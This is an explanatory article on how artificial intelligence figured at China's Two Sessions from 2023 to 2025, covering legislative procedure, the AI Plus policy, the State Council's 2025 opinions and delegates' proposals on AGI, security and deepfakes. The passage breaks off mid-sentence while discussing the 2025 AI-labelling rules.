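# Artificial intelligence at China's Two Sessions, 2023 to 2025

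## How the Two Sessions work and how a proposal can become law

The Two Sessions (*lianghui* in Chinese) are the annual meetings of China's national legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), and its top political advisory body, the National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC). Both bodies meet in Beijing at the same time in early March, in recent years for about a week. The premier sets out the government's tasks for the year, and the NPC votes on the budget. Every year since 2015, it has also voted on at least one law. Thousands of delegates and advisers also submit requests. Artificial intelligence came up at the sessions in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The premier's 2024 report named a policy called AI Plus, and delegates and advisers asked for measures on issues from deepfakes to human-level AI. Some of them wanted a national AI law. What such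 a request can lead to depends a good deal on who submits it and in what kind of document.

### The institutions and the people in them

Under China's constitution, the NPC is the "highest organ of State power". It can amend the constitution, fill the top state offices, pass the most important laws and approve the central budget, according to NPC Observer's *FAQs*. (NPC Observer is a website on the legislature founded and managed by Changhao Wei, a research scholar at Yale Law School.) The current NPC, the 14th, first met in March 2023 and serves until March 2028. It started with 2,977 delegates, including 969 Party and government officials (just under a third), 634 technical personnel, and 497 workers and farmers, according to China Daily's *Deputies to 14th NPC broadly representative* (2023).

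An assembly of that size, in session for a week, does little lawmaking itself. The NPC Standing Committee, with about 170 members, meets for a few days every two months and passes the great majority of China's laws. Ten special committees of NPC delegates each cover a field, such as finance or education and science, and draft some bills. The ministries of the State Council, China's cabinet led by the premier, do much of the other drafting.

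The CPPCC has no lawmaking power. Around 2,100 members were due to attend its 2025 session, and they also sit in on the NPC's meeting without a vote, according to Xinhua's *What to know about CPPCC in China's democratic process* (2025). They represent 34 "sectors", including the Communist Party, eight smaller permitted parties, science and technology, religious bodies, and Hong Kong. At least 60 percent of the members of each new committee must come from outside the Communist Party. All members must still uphold the Party's leadership, according to the CPPCC National Committee's *Introduction to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference* (2024).

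Heads of technology companies sit in both bodies, and the selection changed markedly in 2023. Chen (2023) reported for Reuters that Pony Ma, the founder of the internet company Tencent, had left the NPC after two terms, and that the founders of NetEase and the search engine Sogou were no longer on the CPPCC list. The chipmakers Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation and Hua Hong gained NPC delegates, and the AI chip designer Cambricon gained a CPPCC member. Liu Qingfeng, head of the speech-recognition and AI company iFlytek, kept his seat in the NPC, and Zhou Hongyi of the cybersecurity firm Qihoo 360 kept his in the CPPCC. Both bodies therefore include people who ask the state for AI policies that would affect the companies they run.

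Formally, 35 electoral units elect the NPC's delegates, but Chen writes that the Communist Party chooses the participants in both bodies every five years. The Party also has final authority over legislation. In its annual legislative plan, *全国人大常委会2025年度立法工作计划* (2025), the NPC Standing Committee undertakes to report major decisions and important matters in its lawmaking to the Party's Central Committee and to seek instructions on them. NPC Observer considers the Standing Committee unlikely to depart from what the Party leadership then decides.

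### Reports, bills, suggestions and proposals

The government work report is the premier's account of the past year and list of tasks for the next. The premier presents it to the NPC on behalf of the State Council, and the delegates discuss it in groups and vote on it. The delegates' comments can lead to limited changes in the text, but the NPC has never rejected a report.

The chairman of the NPC Standing Committee delivers a separate report on the committee's work a few days into the session, as Zhao (2024) did with *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* on March 8, 2024. The report previews the year's legislation. The 2025 edition listed 34 bills for the coming months. In *March 2025*, an issue of the NPC Observer newsletter, Changhao Wei (2025) expected most of them to reappear in the formal legislative plan that follows each spring.

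Delegates and CPPCC members submit papers of three other kinds, and English-language coverage often blurs them. Xinhua's *Lawmakers submit 298 proposals to annual legislative session* (2024), for example, uses "proposals" for what are properly delegate bills, while the same word is the standard English name for the submissions of CPPCC members. The differences are these:

- A **delegate bill** needs the signatures of at least 30 NPC delegates, or the backing of a whole delegation. It asks the legislature itself to act, nearly always by passing or amending a law. An NPC special committee answers for it.
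- A **suggestion** needs only one NPC delegate. It can go to a wide range of state bodies, most often a ministry, and the recipient must reply within a few months. A suggestion may also call for a law, but it does not enter the procedure for bills.
- A **CPPCC proposal** comes from the advisory body's members and has no legislative force. It too must receive a reply, whether or not the government adopts it.

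Suggestions and CPPCC proposals far outnumber bills. State Council departments handled 7,955 suggestions and 4,525 CPPCC proposals in 2023, more than 95 percent of each, according to People's Daily (2024). A government spokesperson said the departments had issued over 2,000 policy measures based on about 4,700 of them. This is the government's own count, and it does not show how many of those measures the ministries would have taken anyway.

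### What happens to a delegate bill

Delegates submit their bills during the March session, before a deadline that in 2024 was noon on the fourth day. The session's secretariat screens the bills and advises the Presidium, a temporary steering body of about 170 delegates, on whether the full NPC should consider any of them. It almost always advises against this. According to NPC Observer's *What Happens to the Delegate Bills Introduced During Annual NPC Sessions?* (2024), only one bill in 45 years has gone straight to the full session. It came from the Guangdong delegation in 1993 and, instead of proposing a law, asked the NPC to authorize a committee to prepare for the handover of Hong Kong.

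There are two reasons for this. First, the organizers fix the agenda well in advance, and a former Standing Committee official has written that adding new bills could introduce "uncertain and uncontrollable factors". Second, many bills are unfit for a vote. In 2021, the last year with data, only 51.8 percent contained the text of a law, and the rest argued that one was needed.

The Presidium therefore refers the bills to the special committees by subject. Over the next four to six months, each committee sends its bills to the ministries and Party bodies concerned for comment and talks to the sponsors. The committees report to the Standing Committee between October and December. The bills are not published, so these reports are the main public record of what the delegates asked for and what the ministries thought of it.

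The committees have no official scale for their answers. NPC Observer sorts them into five groups, according to how close the request is to becoming law:

1. The law passed later that year. The committee notes that the drafters studied the bill and took up some of its points.
2. A draft is already before the legislature. The committee promises to consider the bill in revising it.
3. The law is on a Standing Committee legislative plan, but no draft has arrived. The committee asks the drafters to study the bill and to speed up.
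4. The law is on no such plan, and the committee thinks it should be. It recommends adding the project in due course.
5. The committee finds the law premature or inadvisable. It may point to existing rules, or recommend lower-level regulations first.

Refusals are seldom direct. When delegates asked in 2024 for a Chips Law to govern the semiconductor industry, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, answered that whether such a law was needed and feasible required more research. The committee agreed, and Changhao Wei (2025), in *February 2025*, took this to mean that no such law would reach the agenda soon. The phrase "when the conditions are ripe" is also vague, because committees use it both for laws that ministries are already drafting and for laws that nobody has started.

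Delegates submitted 271 bills in 2023, 298 in 2024 and 269 in 2025 (268 of them legislative), compared with an average of 465 a year from 2013 to 2022. *May 2025* (Changhao Wei, 2025) tentatively attributes the fall to vetting. Since 2020 the Standing Committee has arranged for ministries to brief delegates on their priorities before submission, and since 2023 the delegations seem to have screened drafts more closely for political and technical quality. The number of suggestions has not fallen, perhaps because a suggestion with a single signature is harder to monitor. A delegate bill now has probably passed through some official filtering before it reaches the secretariat.

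Delegate bills do not directly become law. Changhao Wei (2024) writes in *January 2024* that the NPC "hasn't directly acted on a delegate bill in decades", and according to the explainer on delegate bills, the same has been true of legislative bills for four decades. Sponsors can hope instead for a place on a legislative plan.

### The ladder of legislative plans

The Standing Committee issues a five-year legislative plan for its term and a more detailed plan each year. The State Council issues its own annual plan for the bills its ministries are preparing for the legislature. Both bodies rank the projects in their plans, and a proposed law's rank is a better guide to its prospects than its inclusion alone.

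| Plan | Rank | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Standing Committee, five-year | Category I | Conditions are fairly ripe; a draft should come up for review within the term |
| | Category II | Work should proceed without delay; a draft comes up when conditions are ripe |
| | Category III | The subject needs more research before anyone settles on a law |
| Standing Committee, annual | Continued review | The draft is already before the legislature; the plan gives a month for its return |
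| | First review | The draft should arrive that year, with no month given |
| | Backup project | Research or drafting goes on; review that year is unlikely |
| State Council, annual | "To be submitted" | The cabinet intends to send the draft to the Standing Committee |
| | "Preparing to submit" | Preparation continues, without the same commitment to submit |

The five-year plan of September 2023 lists 79 projects in Category I and 51 in Category II, according to a full translation by NPC Observer (2023). Category III names about a dozen broad areas. A paragraph at the end of Category I also allows for unlisted laws on subjects the Party leadership prioritizes. The annual plan for 2025 lists 14 bills for continued review and 23 for a first review. The State Council's *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), taken from its legislative plan for that year, lists 17 bills "to be submitted" and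 another 34 it was "preparing to submit".

None of these ranks is a guarantee. Zhao Leji, the Standing Committee's chairman, has described the five-year plan as guiding in nature and open to adjustment. NPC Observer places it between a binding document and a recommendation. The record supports this, as the previous two NPCs reviewed about 75 percent of their Category I projects and 25 percent of those in Category II. Projects can also move up. *China's National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (NPC Observer, 2023) gives the example of the Counterespionage Law revision, a promoted backup project that passed in April 2023.

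Once a project has its place, a ministry, a special committee or the Standing Committee's own legal staff writes the draft, which can take years. The Standing Committee then normally reviews the draft at three separate sessions, with public comment in between, and passes it by a simple majority of all its members. A law passes about ten months after its first review on average, so most of the wait comes before that review.

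### How much delegates matter

Foreign commentators often dismiss the NPC as a rubber stamp, and its voting record supports them. The full NPC has never voted down a bill, a report, a budget or a nomination. In 2021 it approved an overhaul of Hong Kong's electoral system with one abstention. The Standing Committee has shown a little more independence. It once failed to pass an amendment to the Highway Law, and it has shelved four other bills indefinitely, most recently in 2017. The 2016 law on foreign non-governmental organizations was also markedly milder than its early drafts. But in recent years, the Standing Committee's votes on politically important bills have tended to be unanimous.

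The case for taking delegates seriously is that they tell the Party what citizens want. According to MacroPolo (2019), the Princeton political scientist Rory Truex argues that the Party rewards delegates who pass on citizens' preferences on nonsensitive matters such as environmental protection. Changhao Wei likewise told *The Diplomat* (Tiezzi, 2023) that delegates represent citizens' interests on such issues even though the full NPC has never voted anything down. A body that approves everything put to it can still pass complaints and ideas upward. But the Party limits this role by deciding which issues are sensitive.

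There is some evidence that the information has effects. Xing Binwen, a law professor at Jilin University, reviewed the committee reports on 10,072 delegate bills from 1983 to 2015 and found that bills had helped to put several major laws on the official agenda, including the consumer protection law of 1993. In 2021, a bill on protecting black soil, the fertile farmland of the northeast, prompted a special committee to draft a law and submit it within the year. A delegate bill came closest to becoming law itself in 2007, when the Standing Committee based an amendment to the Civil Procedure Law mainly on a bill whose lead sponsor was the president of a provincial high court. Nothing similar has happened since. The Household Registration Law has moved much more slowly. Delegates had been asking for it for years when a special committee conceded in 2002 that the existing rules were out of date,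 and it first became a formal project in a five-year plan in 2023. Xing notes that it is harder to tell how much bills shape the wording of laws, because outsiders cannot read the bills.

When delegates met in March 2023, China already had binding rules on two uses of AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had issued them with other agencies. The rules on recommendation algorithms had been in force since March 2022, and those on "deep synthesis", the use of AI to generate or alter text, images, audio and video, since January 2023. Both were departmental rules, which rank below statutes. An AI Law would have been the country's first national legislation on the subject, as Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) pointed out that June.

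## AI in the government work reports and the AI Plus initiative

Premier Li Keqiang mentioned neither set of rules when he addressed the NPC on March 5, 2023. His *Report on the Work of the Government* (2023) named artificial intelligence once, in a list of past achievements. His successor, Li Qiang, announced the AI Plus policy in the *Report on the Work of the Government* (2024). In the *Report on the Work of the Government* (2025), Li Qiang promised support for large AI models, AI-enabled phones and robots. None of the three reports contains a sentence on the risks or regulation of AI.

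| Report | AI in the review of past work | AI among the tasks ahead | Nearest passage to AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, Li Keqiang | One of ten fields with recent innovations | None | Stronger cybersecurity, data security and protection of personal information since 2018 |
| 2024, Li Qiang | A frontier area with many innovations, alongside quantum technology | More research and use of AI; launch of AI Plus | A promise of better internet and data security |
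| 2025, Li Qiang | New achievements, alongside integrated circuits and quantum technology | Funding for "embodied AI"; AI Plus, with large models, devices and robots | A promise to balance new technologies against the need to move workers to other jobs |

### A single mention in 2023

The 2023 report was Li Keqiang's last, and most of it reviewed the previous five years. AI came ninth in a list of ten fields, between airliner manufacturing and biomedicine. The section on tasks for the coming year was much shorter, probably because a new government was about to take office. In it, Li asked for faster digitalization of traditional industries and more research on "cutting-edge technologies", but did not say which ones. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only the previous November. The report's timing and format may therefore explain its brief treatment of AI as much as any judgment about the technology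 does.

Wang Zhigang, the minister of science and technology, told reporters that day that ChatGPT's ability to deliver results in real time was "very difficult to achieve", according to South China Morning Post's *China's 'two sessions' 2023* (2023). Wang said China had done years of research on language processing and had some achievements, but would have to "wait and see" whether it could match OpenAI's results. He added that companies needed to keep ethical concerns in mind. The newspaper named censorship and restrictions on chips as obstacles for Chinese developers.

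### AI Plus and "new quality productive forces"

A year later, Li Qiang's first report as premier listed AI among the government's tasks. In one sentence, he promised to expand research on big data and AI and the use of both, launch "an AI Plus initiative", and build digital industry clusters that could compete internationally. He did not define AI Plus, set a target for it or name a ministry to run it.

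The sentence comes from a passage on the digital economy, within the first of the report's ten major tasks, which was to modernize the industrial system and develop "new quality productive forces" faster. Xi Jinping, China's leader, had introduced the phrase in September 2023 while inspecting Heilongjiang, a northeastern province. In *Premier calls for promotion of AI*, written for China Daily, Mo (2024) explained that it means advanced productivity that has broken with traditional ways of growing an economy and relies on cutting-edge technology, high efficiency and high quality. Li Qiang also listed hydrogen power, new materials, innovative drugs, commercial spaceflight and quantum technology under the same heading, so AI Plus began as one of several hoped-for sources of growth.

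The surrounding sentences suggest what the government had in mind. Li wanted to digitalize manufacturing and services, build "smart cities and digital villages", help small firms adopt digital tools, and create a unified national computing system. State media added little about AI Plus itself. Xinhua's *China to launch AI Plus initiative* (2024) was one sentence long. Global Times' *China to launch AI Plus initiative* (2024) said the policy would integrate AI more deeply with the "real economy", meaning the production of goods and services rather than finance.

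Xu and Castro (2024), in *What's Next After the Two Sessions for AI in China*, called the content of AI Plus an open question and looked for clues in the proposals of delegates and advisers. They also noted that the name followed the pattern of "Internet+" and "Smart+", which earlier work reports had introduced in 2015 and 2019. Li Keqiang's 2023 report still mentioned Internet+, eight years after its launch, so such a slogan can last long enough for ministries and provinces to work out what it means in practice.

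Xu and Castro concluded that the government's emphasis had moved from developing AI to applying it. Senior officials' statements that month support this only in part. Shortly before the session, Zheng Shanjie, the head of the National Development and Reform Commission, toured AI companies and research institutes in Beijing, including the search company Baidu, the model developers Baichuan and Zhipu, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (also known as Zhiyuan). He asked them for stronger research as well as wider industrial use, according to the journalist William Zheng (2024) in *China's 'two sessions' 2024*.

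Li Qiang visited two of the same places, Baidu and the academy, on March 13, two days after the NPC adopted the report. He also visited a test zone for self-driving cars and Naura, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. At Baidu he asked for more uses of AI and "a more relaxed environment" for the industry. At the academy he asked for breakthroughs in core technologies to match the most advanced in the world. At a meeting afterwards he called AI an important engine of new quality productive forces and said China needed forward-looking planning, more computing power, better algorithms and more use of data. Mo records no remark by Li on the dangers of AI. Li's only caution was economic. He said plans for the new industries should follow the laws of industrial development and suit local conditions.

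### Large models, devices and robots in 2025

By the next session, DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up with an open-source AI model, had become famous worldwide. Wu Qing, China's chief securities regulator, said at a press conference that anyone who didn't mention DeepSeek seemed behind the times. Xinhua's Yao, Zhao and Huang (2025) reported in *AI in spotlight at China's "two sessions"* that "large-scale AI models" and "embodied AI" (AI with a physical form, such as a robot) had appeared in a government work report for the first time.

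Li Qiang listed embodied AI with biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G as "industries of the future", for which the government would set up a mechanism to increase funding. He put large models under AI Plus, for which he now gave some specifics. The government would support the models' "extensive application" and develop a new generation of devices and manufacturing equipment, such as internet-connected electric cars, AI-enabled phones and computers, and intelligent robots.

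The stated aim was to combine digital technology with China's manufacturing strengths and large market. The choice of products fits this aim. Li had said in the previous year's report that China made over 60 percent of the world's electric vehicles. AI Plus now included specific products for manufacturers to build, although Li still set no figures or deadlines.

Chen Changsheng, the deputy head of the group that drafted the 2025 report, gave a fuller explanation, which the research firm China Policy summarized. According to China Policy's *government work report reaffirms AI+ initiative* (2025), Chen described five priorities:

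- the adoption of AI in industry, agriculture and services, with models for specialized uses
- AI-powered devices, which Chinese manufacturers could bring to market quickly
- large-scale demonstrations in fields such as education, health care and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and other low-flying aircraft
- core technology, data, computing and support for young researchers
- international cooperation

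Chen also warned that too many "private deployments" of AI would fragment the market. He wanted wide adoption and fast improvement, so that innovation and commercial use would reinforce each other. He discussed governance only in the context of international cooperation. He cited the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that China put forward in 2023, and said that China supported UN-led discussions on AI safety and regulation.

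Lou Qinjian, the spokesperson for the NPC session, also discussed the initiative, mainly as a matter of access to technology. Lou said it would narrow the gap between countries and keep innovation from becoming "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy". Chinese officials thus presented governance to a foreign audience partly as a question of who gets to use AI. Many delegates and advisers likewise discussed AI Plus in terms of its uses, from hospitals to home appliances, though some asked for rules against misuse.

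### The State Council's 2025 opinions

The policy received its full text almost eighteen months after its announcement. In August 2025 the cabinet sent provincial governments and ministries a set of "opinions", a form of policy document that tells them what to work toward. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) divides AI Plus into six areas:

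| Area | Examples of what the State Council wants |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | AI-driven discovery, scientific models, shared research data |
| Industry | Companies built around AI, smart factories, farm robots |
| Consumption | AI assistants and companionship apps, wearables, smart home devices |
| People's livelihoods | AI skills training, virtual teachers, health assistants, help with elder care |
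| Governance | AI in city management, government services, disaster prevention and public security |
| Global cooperation | Open-source technology, help for developing countries, a central role for the United Nations |

The opinions also set numerical targets, which the work reports lacked. The "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users) should exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. By 2035, China should have fully entered an "intelligent economy" and "smart society". The State Council does not explain the penetration rate, which could mean the share of people, of companies or of devices sold. A single rate for phones and AI agents is especially hard to interpret, because many people own a smartphone without giving an agent any tasks. The percentages are best read as a signal to officials about the pace the government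 expects.

After the six areas, the State Council lists eight kinds of support, including computing power, data, open-source software and talent. The last two are law and safety. On law, it wants to improve AI-related laws, regulations and ethical codes and to "advance legislative work" for the healthy development of AI. It also wants to improve the existing systems under which providers undergo security assessments and file information with the authorities.

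The paragraph on safety covers known faults of current systems: opaque models, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic bias. Its remedies are advance assessment, technical monitoring, risk warnings and an emergency response system, with stricter or looser management depending on the category and level of risk. It does not mention the use of AI to make weapons or the possibility that people lose control of advanced systems, though the section on global cooperation does call for AI that is "safe, reliable, and controllable". The translator notes that the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety from accidents and security against deliberate harm, so an English reader cannot always tell which the drafters meant.

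The plan gives employment more attention than the work reports do. The State Council wants officials to use AI to assess risks to employment and to steer innovation toward fields that create many jobs. It assigns overall coordination to the National Development and Reform Commission. At a press briefing on the plan, the commission also promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition", according to Yicai Global's *China's Top Planning Agency Issues Roadmap*. Chen Changsheng had earlier raised a similar concern about fragmentation. In both cases, officials worried that a push for adoption could waste money.

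### Industrial policy and the place of safety

Judging by the three work reports, the premiers treated AI as industrial policy, mentioning it only in passages about innovation or industry. Li Qiang's reports each have a chapter on preventing risks, but it mainly covers the property market, local government debt and weak financial institutions.

Lack of space does not fully explain this. In the chapter of the 2025 report that covers AI Plus, Li Qiang promised the "safe and sound development" of commercial space, the low-altitude economy and deep-sea technology, and said the government would keep cross-border data flows "under regulation". He also wanted online platforms to develop in a "well-regulated" way. The promise of safe development extended to "other emerging industries", which might include AI, but Li listed embodied AI separately and attached no such condition to it.

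China regulates AI through other documents. The rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis were already in force when Li Keqiang spoke in 2023. Nearly 200 generative AI models had completed registration by 2024, according to Xinhua's *'AI Plus' discussions add futuristic vibes to political gatherings* (2025). Plans for new laws belong mainly in the legislative plans and the Standing Committee's own work report. Ministers can also address the subject separately, and one of them, Wang Zhigang, raised AI ethics on the same day that the premier left it out.

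This reply is right that regulation exists, and a reader who relied on the work report alone would miss most of what the Chinese government does about AI. But it does not fully answer the point about priorities. Officials read the report to learn what the leadership wants from them that year, and no premier listed AI safety among those tasks in any of the three years. The 2025 opinions cover both adoption and safety, but they still put more emphasis on adoption. The State Council set percentages and dates for the spread of AI devices and agents, and gave no comparable target for safety assessments or emergency systems.

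The five-year planning documents that followed gave more space to AI governance. In October 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted its proposal for the 2026–2030 plan, which Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)* translates. The Committee wanted China to "seize the commanding heights" of industrial AI and, in the next sentence, to strengthen AI governance and improve the relevant laws and ethical guidelines. The resulting plan of March 2026, the state's main economic plan, covers safety alongside the language of AI Plus. It includes a "full life-cycle risk management system for AI" and clearer rights and responsibilities for developers, operators and users, as The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reported.

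## Delegates' proposals on AGI, security and deepfakes

Delegates and CPPCC members said more about AI's dangers than the premiers did, but exactly what they asked for is harder to establish because most of the texts are unpublished. *Two Sessions on AI*, Yu's survey of the 2024 proposals for the newsletter ChinaTalk, therefore draws on Chinese press coverage, which in turn relied on interviews and statements from the proposers, often from before the sessions opened. The record is fullest for famous company founders. It rarely shows whether someone submitted a proposal as announced or how a ministry replied.

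Many of the proposers also stood to gain from their proposals. ChinaTalk's *Top 10 NPC Delegate Proposals* noted that delegates often write about the industries they work in. They may know those industries well, but a request for state money needs more scrutiny when the person making it is likely to receive some of it.

### 2023: catching up with ChatGPT

In 2023, Zhu Songchun, a computer scientist at Peking University and a CPPCC member, asked the state to treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, as a new "Two Bombs, One Satellite". That Mao-era programme concentrated the country's scientists and money on nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 and launched its first satellite in 1970, and the programme remains a symbol of what a poor country can achieve through central direction.

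Zhu called AGI the equivalent of an atomic bomb in information technology, according to translated reports in ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’*. He expected it to transform military affairs, industry and how the state manages society. He asked for a national plan to build research centres, companies and investment funds under Chinese control, and warned that the gap with the United States could widen. Zhu directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which would be an obvious candidate for funding under such a plan.

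Zhou Hongyi of Qihoo 360, also a CPPCC member, asked the state to pair large technology companies, which could have included his own, with leading research institutes, following the example of Microsoft and OpenAI. He told Peng (2023), in *AI大模型技术攻关需产研协同创新*, that OpenAI had concentrated on research while Microsoft supplied engineering and a sense of what makes a good product. Zhou also asked the state to support several national open-source projects for large models.

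NPC delegate Liu Qingfeng of iFlytek asked for a national data-sharing platform and a public computing platform where research institutes and start-ups could train models. He wanted Chinese models to run on Chinese chips and operating systems, partly because of national policy and partly because iFlytek was under US sanctions over surveillance in Xinjiang.

Two other CPPCC members focused more on the risks. Qi Xiangdong heads Qi An Xin, a cybersecurity company that sells tools for detecting threats and finding software flaws. He warned that ChatGPT could make skilled hackers better and let people who cannot code become hackers. He recommended training more security specialists and using the same technology to detect threats and find software flaws.

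Kou Gang, a professor who works on big data at the Southwestern University of Finance and Economics, mainly wanted research funding, better datasets and a national network linking China's computing centres. He also warned of legal dangers, saying that models could leak personal data and trade secrets, give out false information, and reuse copyrighted work without permission. He asked the state to revise its internet laws, set "red lines" for general-purpose models and generative AI, and build platforms to monitor AI content.

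A reader commented on ChinaTalk's collection that the plans did not mention AI safety. The comment is fair to the proposals in the collection if safety means keeping control of very capable systems. Zhu treated AGI's military importance as a reason to build it first. Lian Yuming, a CPPCC member who wanted stronger protection of data rights in the courts, said people need not worry about AI replacing them.

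The claim is wrong if it covers every kind of safety, because Qi and Kou had both described specific harms. Min Weidong, an NPC delegate who heads a metaverse research institute in Nanchang, asked for legislation to make the use of AI fair and responsible. iChongqing's *Reform Education to Foster Responsible Use of ChatGPT* (2023) reported in May 2023 that nine CPPCC members had also jointly called for standards for developing and using a Chinese ChatGPT.

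### 2024: industrial uses and "sovereign AI"

A year later, according to Yu, most delegates saw AGI as a distant goal with little bearing on China's economy. They understood AI Plus, which Li Qiang had just announced, as a way to make industry more productive. Zhou Hongyi, for example, now said that China needed time to catch up in general-purpose models but could compete in specialized uses. *Xiaomi's Lei Jun, Other Tech Bosses Submit AI Proposals* (Lv, 2024) reports his argument that in some fields a model with 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) was enough and one with 100 billion was unnecessary. Zhou wanted government bodies and state-owned companies to lead by offering tasks on which to try such models. Xu and Castro list the "Microsoft + OpenAI" idea among the proposals of 2024, but Zhou had described it to Peng a year earlier.

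Zhang Yunquan, a CPPCC member and researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, still wanted a large state programme, but his purpose was to keep China from depending on foreigners, who could then use sanctions against it. He borrowed the term "sovereign AI" from the American chipmaker Nvidia for a country's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. He complained that Chinese companies were building too many similar models, often on foreign open-source ones, and that this scattered the country's limited computing power. He asked the state to form teams in the manner of "Two Bombs, One Satellite".

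South China Morning Post's *‘Two sessions’ 2024* (2024) adds that Zhang did not think the government's existing project to move computing work to the western provinces would help, because it mainly served ordinary data centres and cloud computing. Zhang's institute specializes in computing technology and could have expected a role in any new programme.

Other CPPCC members described the same dependence from their employers' perspective. Cao Peng, who chairs the technology committee of the online retailer JD.com, wanted the government to promote Chinese-made AI chips and cited JD.com's use of domestic hardware as an example. Zhou Yuan, the founder of the question-and-answer site Zhihu, said Chinese made up less than 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's training data and asked for more sharing and trading of Chinese data. Zhang Qin of the state broadcaster CCTV feared that models trained on Western data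 would erase Chinese cultural knowledge, and thought CCTV should lead the collection of better material.

Liu Qingfeng was the main exception to the turn away from AGI. He expected iFlytek's model to match GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, within six months, but thought GPT-5 could widen the gap again to more than a year. He said China could close it in one or two years with enough coordinated support. His plan sought to speed up AGI development through basic research, computing, data and domestic open-source platforms, and it also included special research projects on the ethical questions AGI raises. Yu does not report which questions the projects would address or how much money they would get.

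Zhou Hongyi went further into the risks. He divided them into three areas:

- **Technical security** concerns the model itself, including its networks, its data and what it generates.
- **Content security** concerns misuse and malicious uses of a model.
- **Human security** concerns the powers of very capable AI and whether people can control it.

Yu took the last of these to mean a possible threat to humanity's existence. An English-language reader could easily have missed this. In *Adviser urges focus on AI security*, Cui (2024) wrote that the dangers in Zhou's proposal involved technology, content and ethics, and gave as examples fraud with deepfakes (realistic AI imitations of real people) and sabotage of a country's political and security systems.

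Zhou asked the state to write security standards for large models and evaluate the models against them. He also wanted developers to build security into models from the start. Neither report describes a test for whether people could keep control of a system. Zhou said AI mattered to the country's fate, and cited OpenAI's removal of a ban on military use as a reason for China to plan ahead and lead. He did not ask for slower development. He suggested that government bodies and state-owned companies work with firms that combine AI and security skills. Yu called this "perhaps self-serving", since Qihoo 360 is such a firm.

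Qi Xiangdong asked the government to support AI security products as it had supported electric cars, with special funds, cheap loans and research grants. Lou Xiangping, the head of China Mobile's branch in Henan province, wanted a system to hold chatbot operators responsible for mishaps. Zhou Yuan asked for reviews of how developers collect and process training data, and for assessments of the social impact and risks of their models.

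### 2025: deepfakes and false information

By March 4, 2025, Fu, a reporter for the financial news agency Cailian Press, had counted nearly ten delegates and members with proposals on AI fakes, fraud or related dangers. The best known was Lei Jun, an NPC delegate and the founder of Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars. Xiaomi published the text of Lei's suggestions, and Laoyaoba (2025), a Chinese technology site, reposted it, so readers can examine his argument directly, which they can't do for most of the others.

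Lei wanted a "single-subject law" on face-swapping and voice cloning. China already had rules on deep synthesis and generative AI, but Lei found them too low in legal rank, too general, and unclear about each department's responsibilities. Victims had to rely on scattered provisions on privacy, reputation and the use of a person's likeness. The new law would set limits on the technology's use, improve the rules of evidence and increase criminal penalties. Lei also asked platforms to develop better detection tools and handle complaints faster, and wanted public education aimed especially at children and older people.

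Lei had a personal interest in the issue, because fake recordings of his voice complaining about traffic and insulting people had drawn over 120 million views during the National Day holiday of October 2024, according to Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. The other four suggestions that Xiaomi published were closer to its business and included faster approval of self-driving cars, consumer subsidies for AI devices, and a new design for electric cars' number plates.

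Global Times' *NPC deputies, CPPCC members call for stronger governance on AI deepfakes* (2025) calls Lei's paper a "motion", but Xiaomi called it a suggestion, so it did not enter the procedure for bills.

Jin Dong, an actor and CPPCC member, told a panel that some viewers had fallen for videos that cloned Jin's face, and asked for better rules. Yao and colleagues reported that swindlers had used AI-generated images of Jin to take money from fans. Sixth Tone's *Two Sessions* listed deepfakes among the session's most debated subjects on social media, along with age discrimination and child protection.

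Fu, Global Times and Zhu, in *The slippery slope*, an article for the Shanghai news site Shine, describe several more proposals:

| Proposer | Body and position | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Li Dongsheng | NPC; founder of the electronics maker TCL | Compulsory labels on AI content; fines or loss of qualifications for providers that omit them |
| Zhong Zheng | NPC; chief financial officer of the appliance maker Midea | Changes to the Copyright Law; warnings on AI videos; checks by software and by people |
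| Gan Huatian | CPPCC; professor at West China Hospital | Stronger measures against AI-generated false information |
| Enzat Tohti | CPPCC; vice president of a social association in Xinjiang | Quick legislation, tighter regulation and more responsibility for platforms |
| Liu Qingfeng | NPC; chairman of iFlytek | A database of reliable sources, credibility labels and regular removal of false AI output |

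The false information was not always fraudulent. Global Times gave the example of AI images of a "buried boy" that circulated after an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025. Liu Qingfeng was concerned that models' own errors could enter the data of later models and be reinforced. A database of reliable sources would also help iFlytek as a developer. TCL and Midea had less obvious commercial interests in their executives' requests, because AI services and online platforms would do most of the labelling and checking.

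### The labelling rules

On March 14, 2025, three days after the sessions ended, the Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies published rules on labelling AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, which took effect on September 1. Providers of AI services must add a visible or audible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The hidden label identifies the provider and the content, according to Xu (2025) in *AI labeling to fight spread of fake info*. Users who post AI-generated material must declare it. App stores must ask developers whether their apps offer generative AI and check their labelling materials, according to a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). Platforms must look for labels and add warnings to unlabelled or suspect material, Caixin's *Tech Brief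 (Sept. 2)* (2025) reported.

The timing might suggest that the regulators were answering Lei and Jin. Xu and Loeb & Loeb both mention the two men's proposals alongside the rules, but neither says that one led to the other, and the dates make it unlikely:

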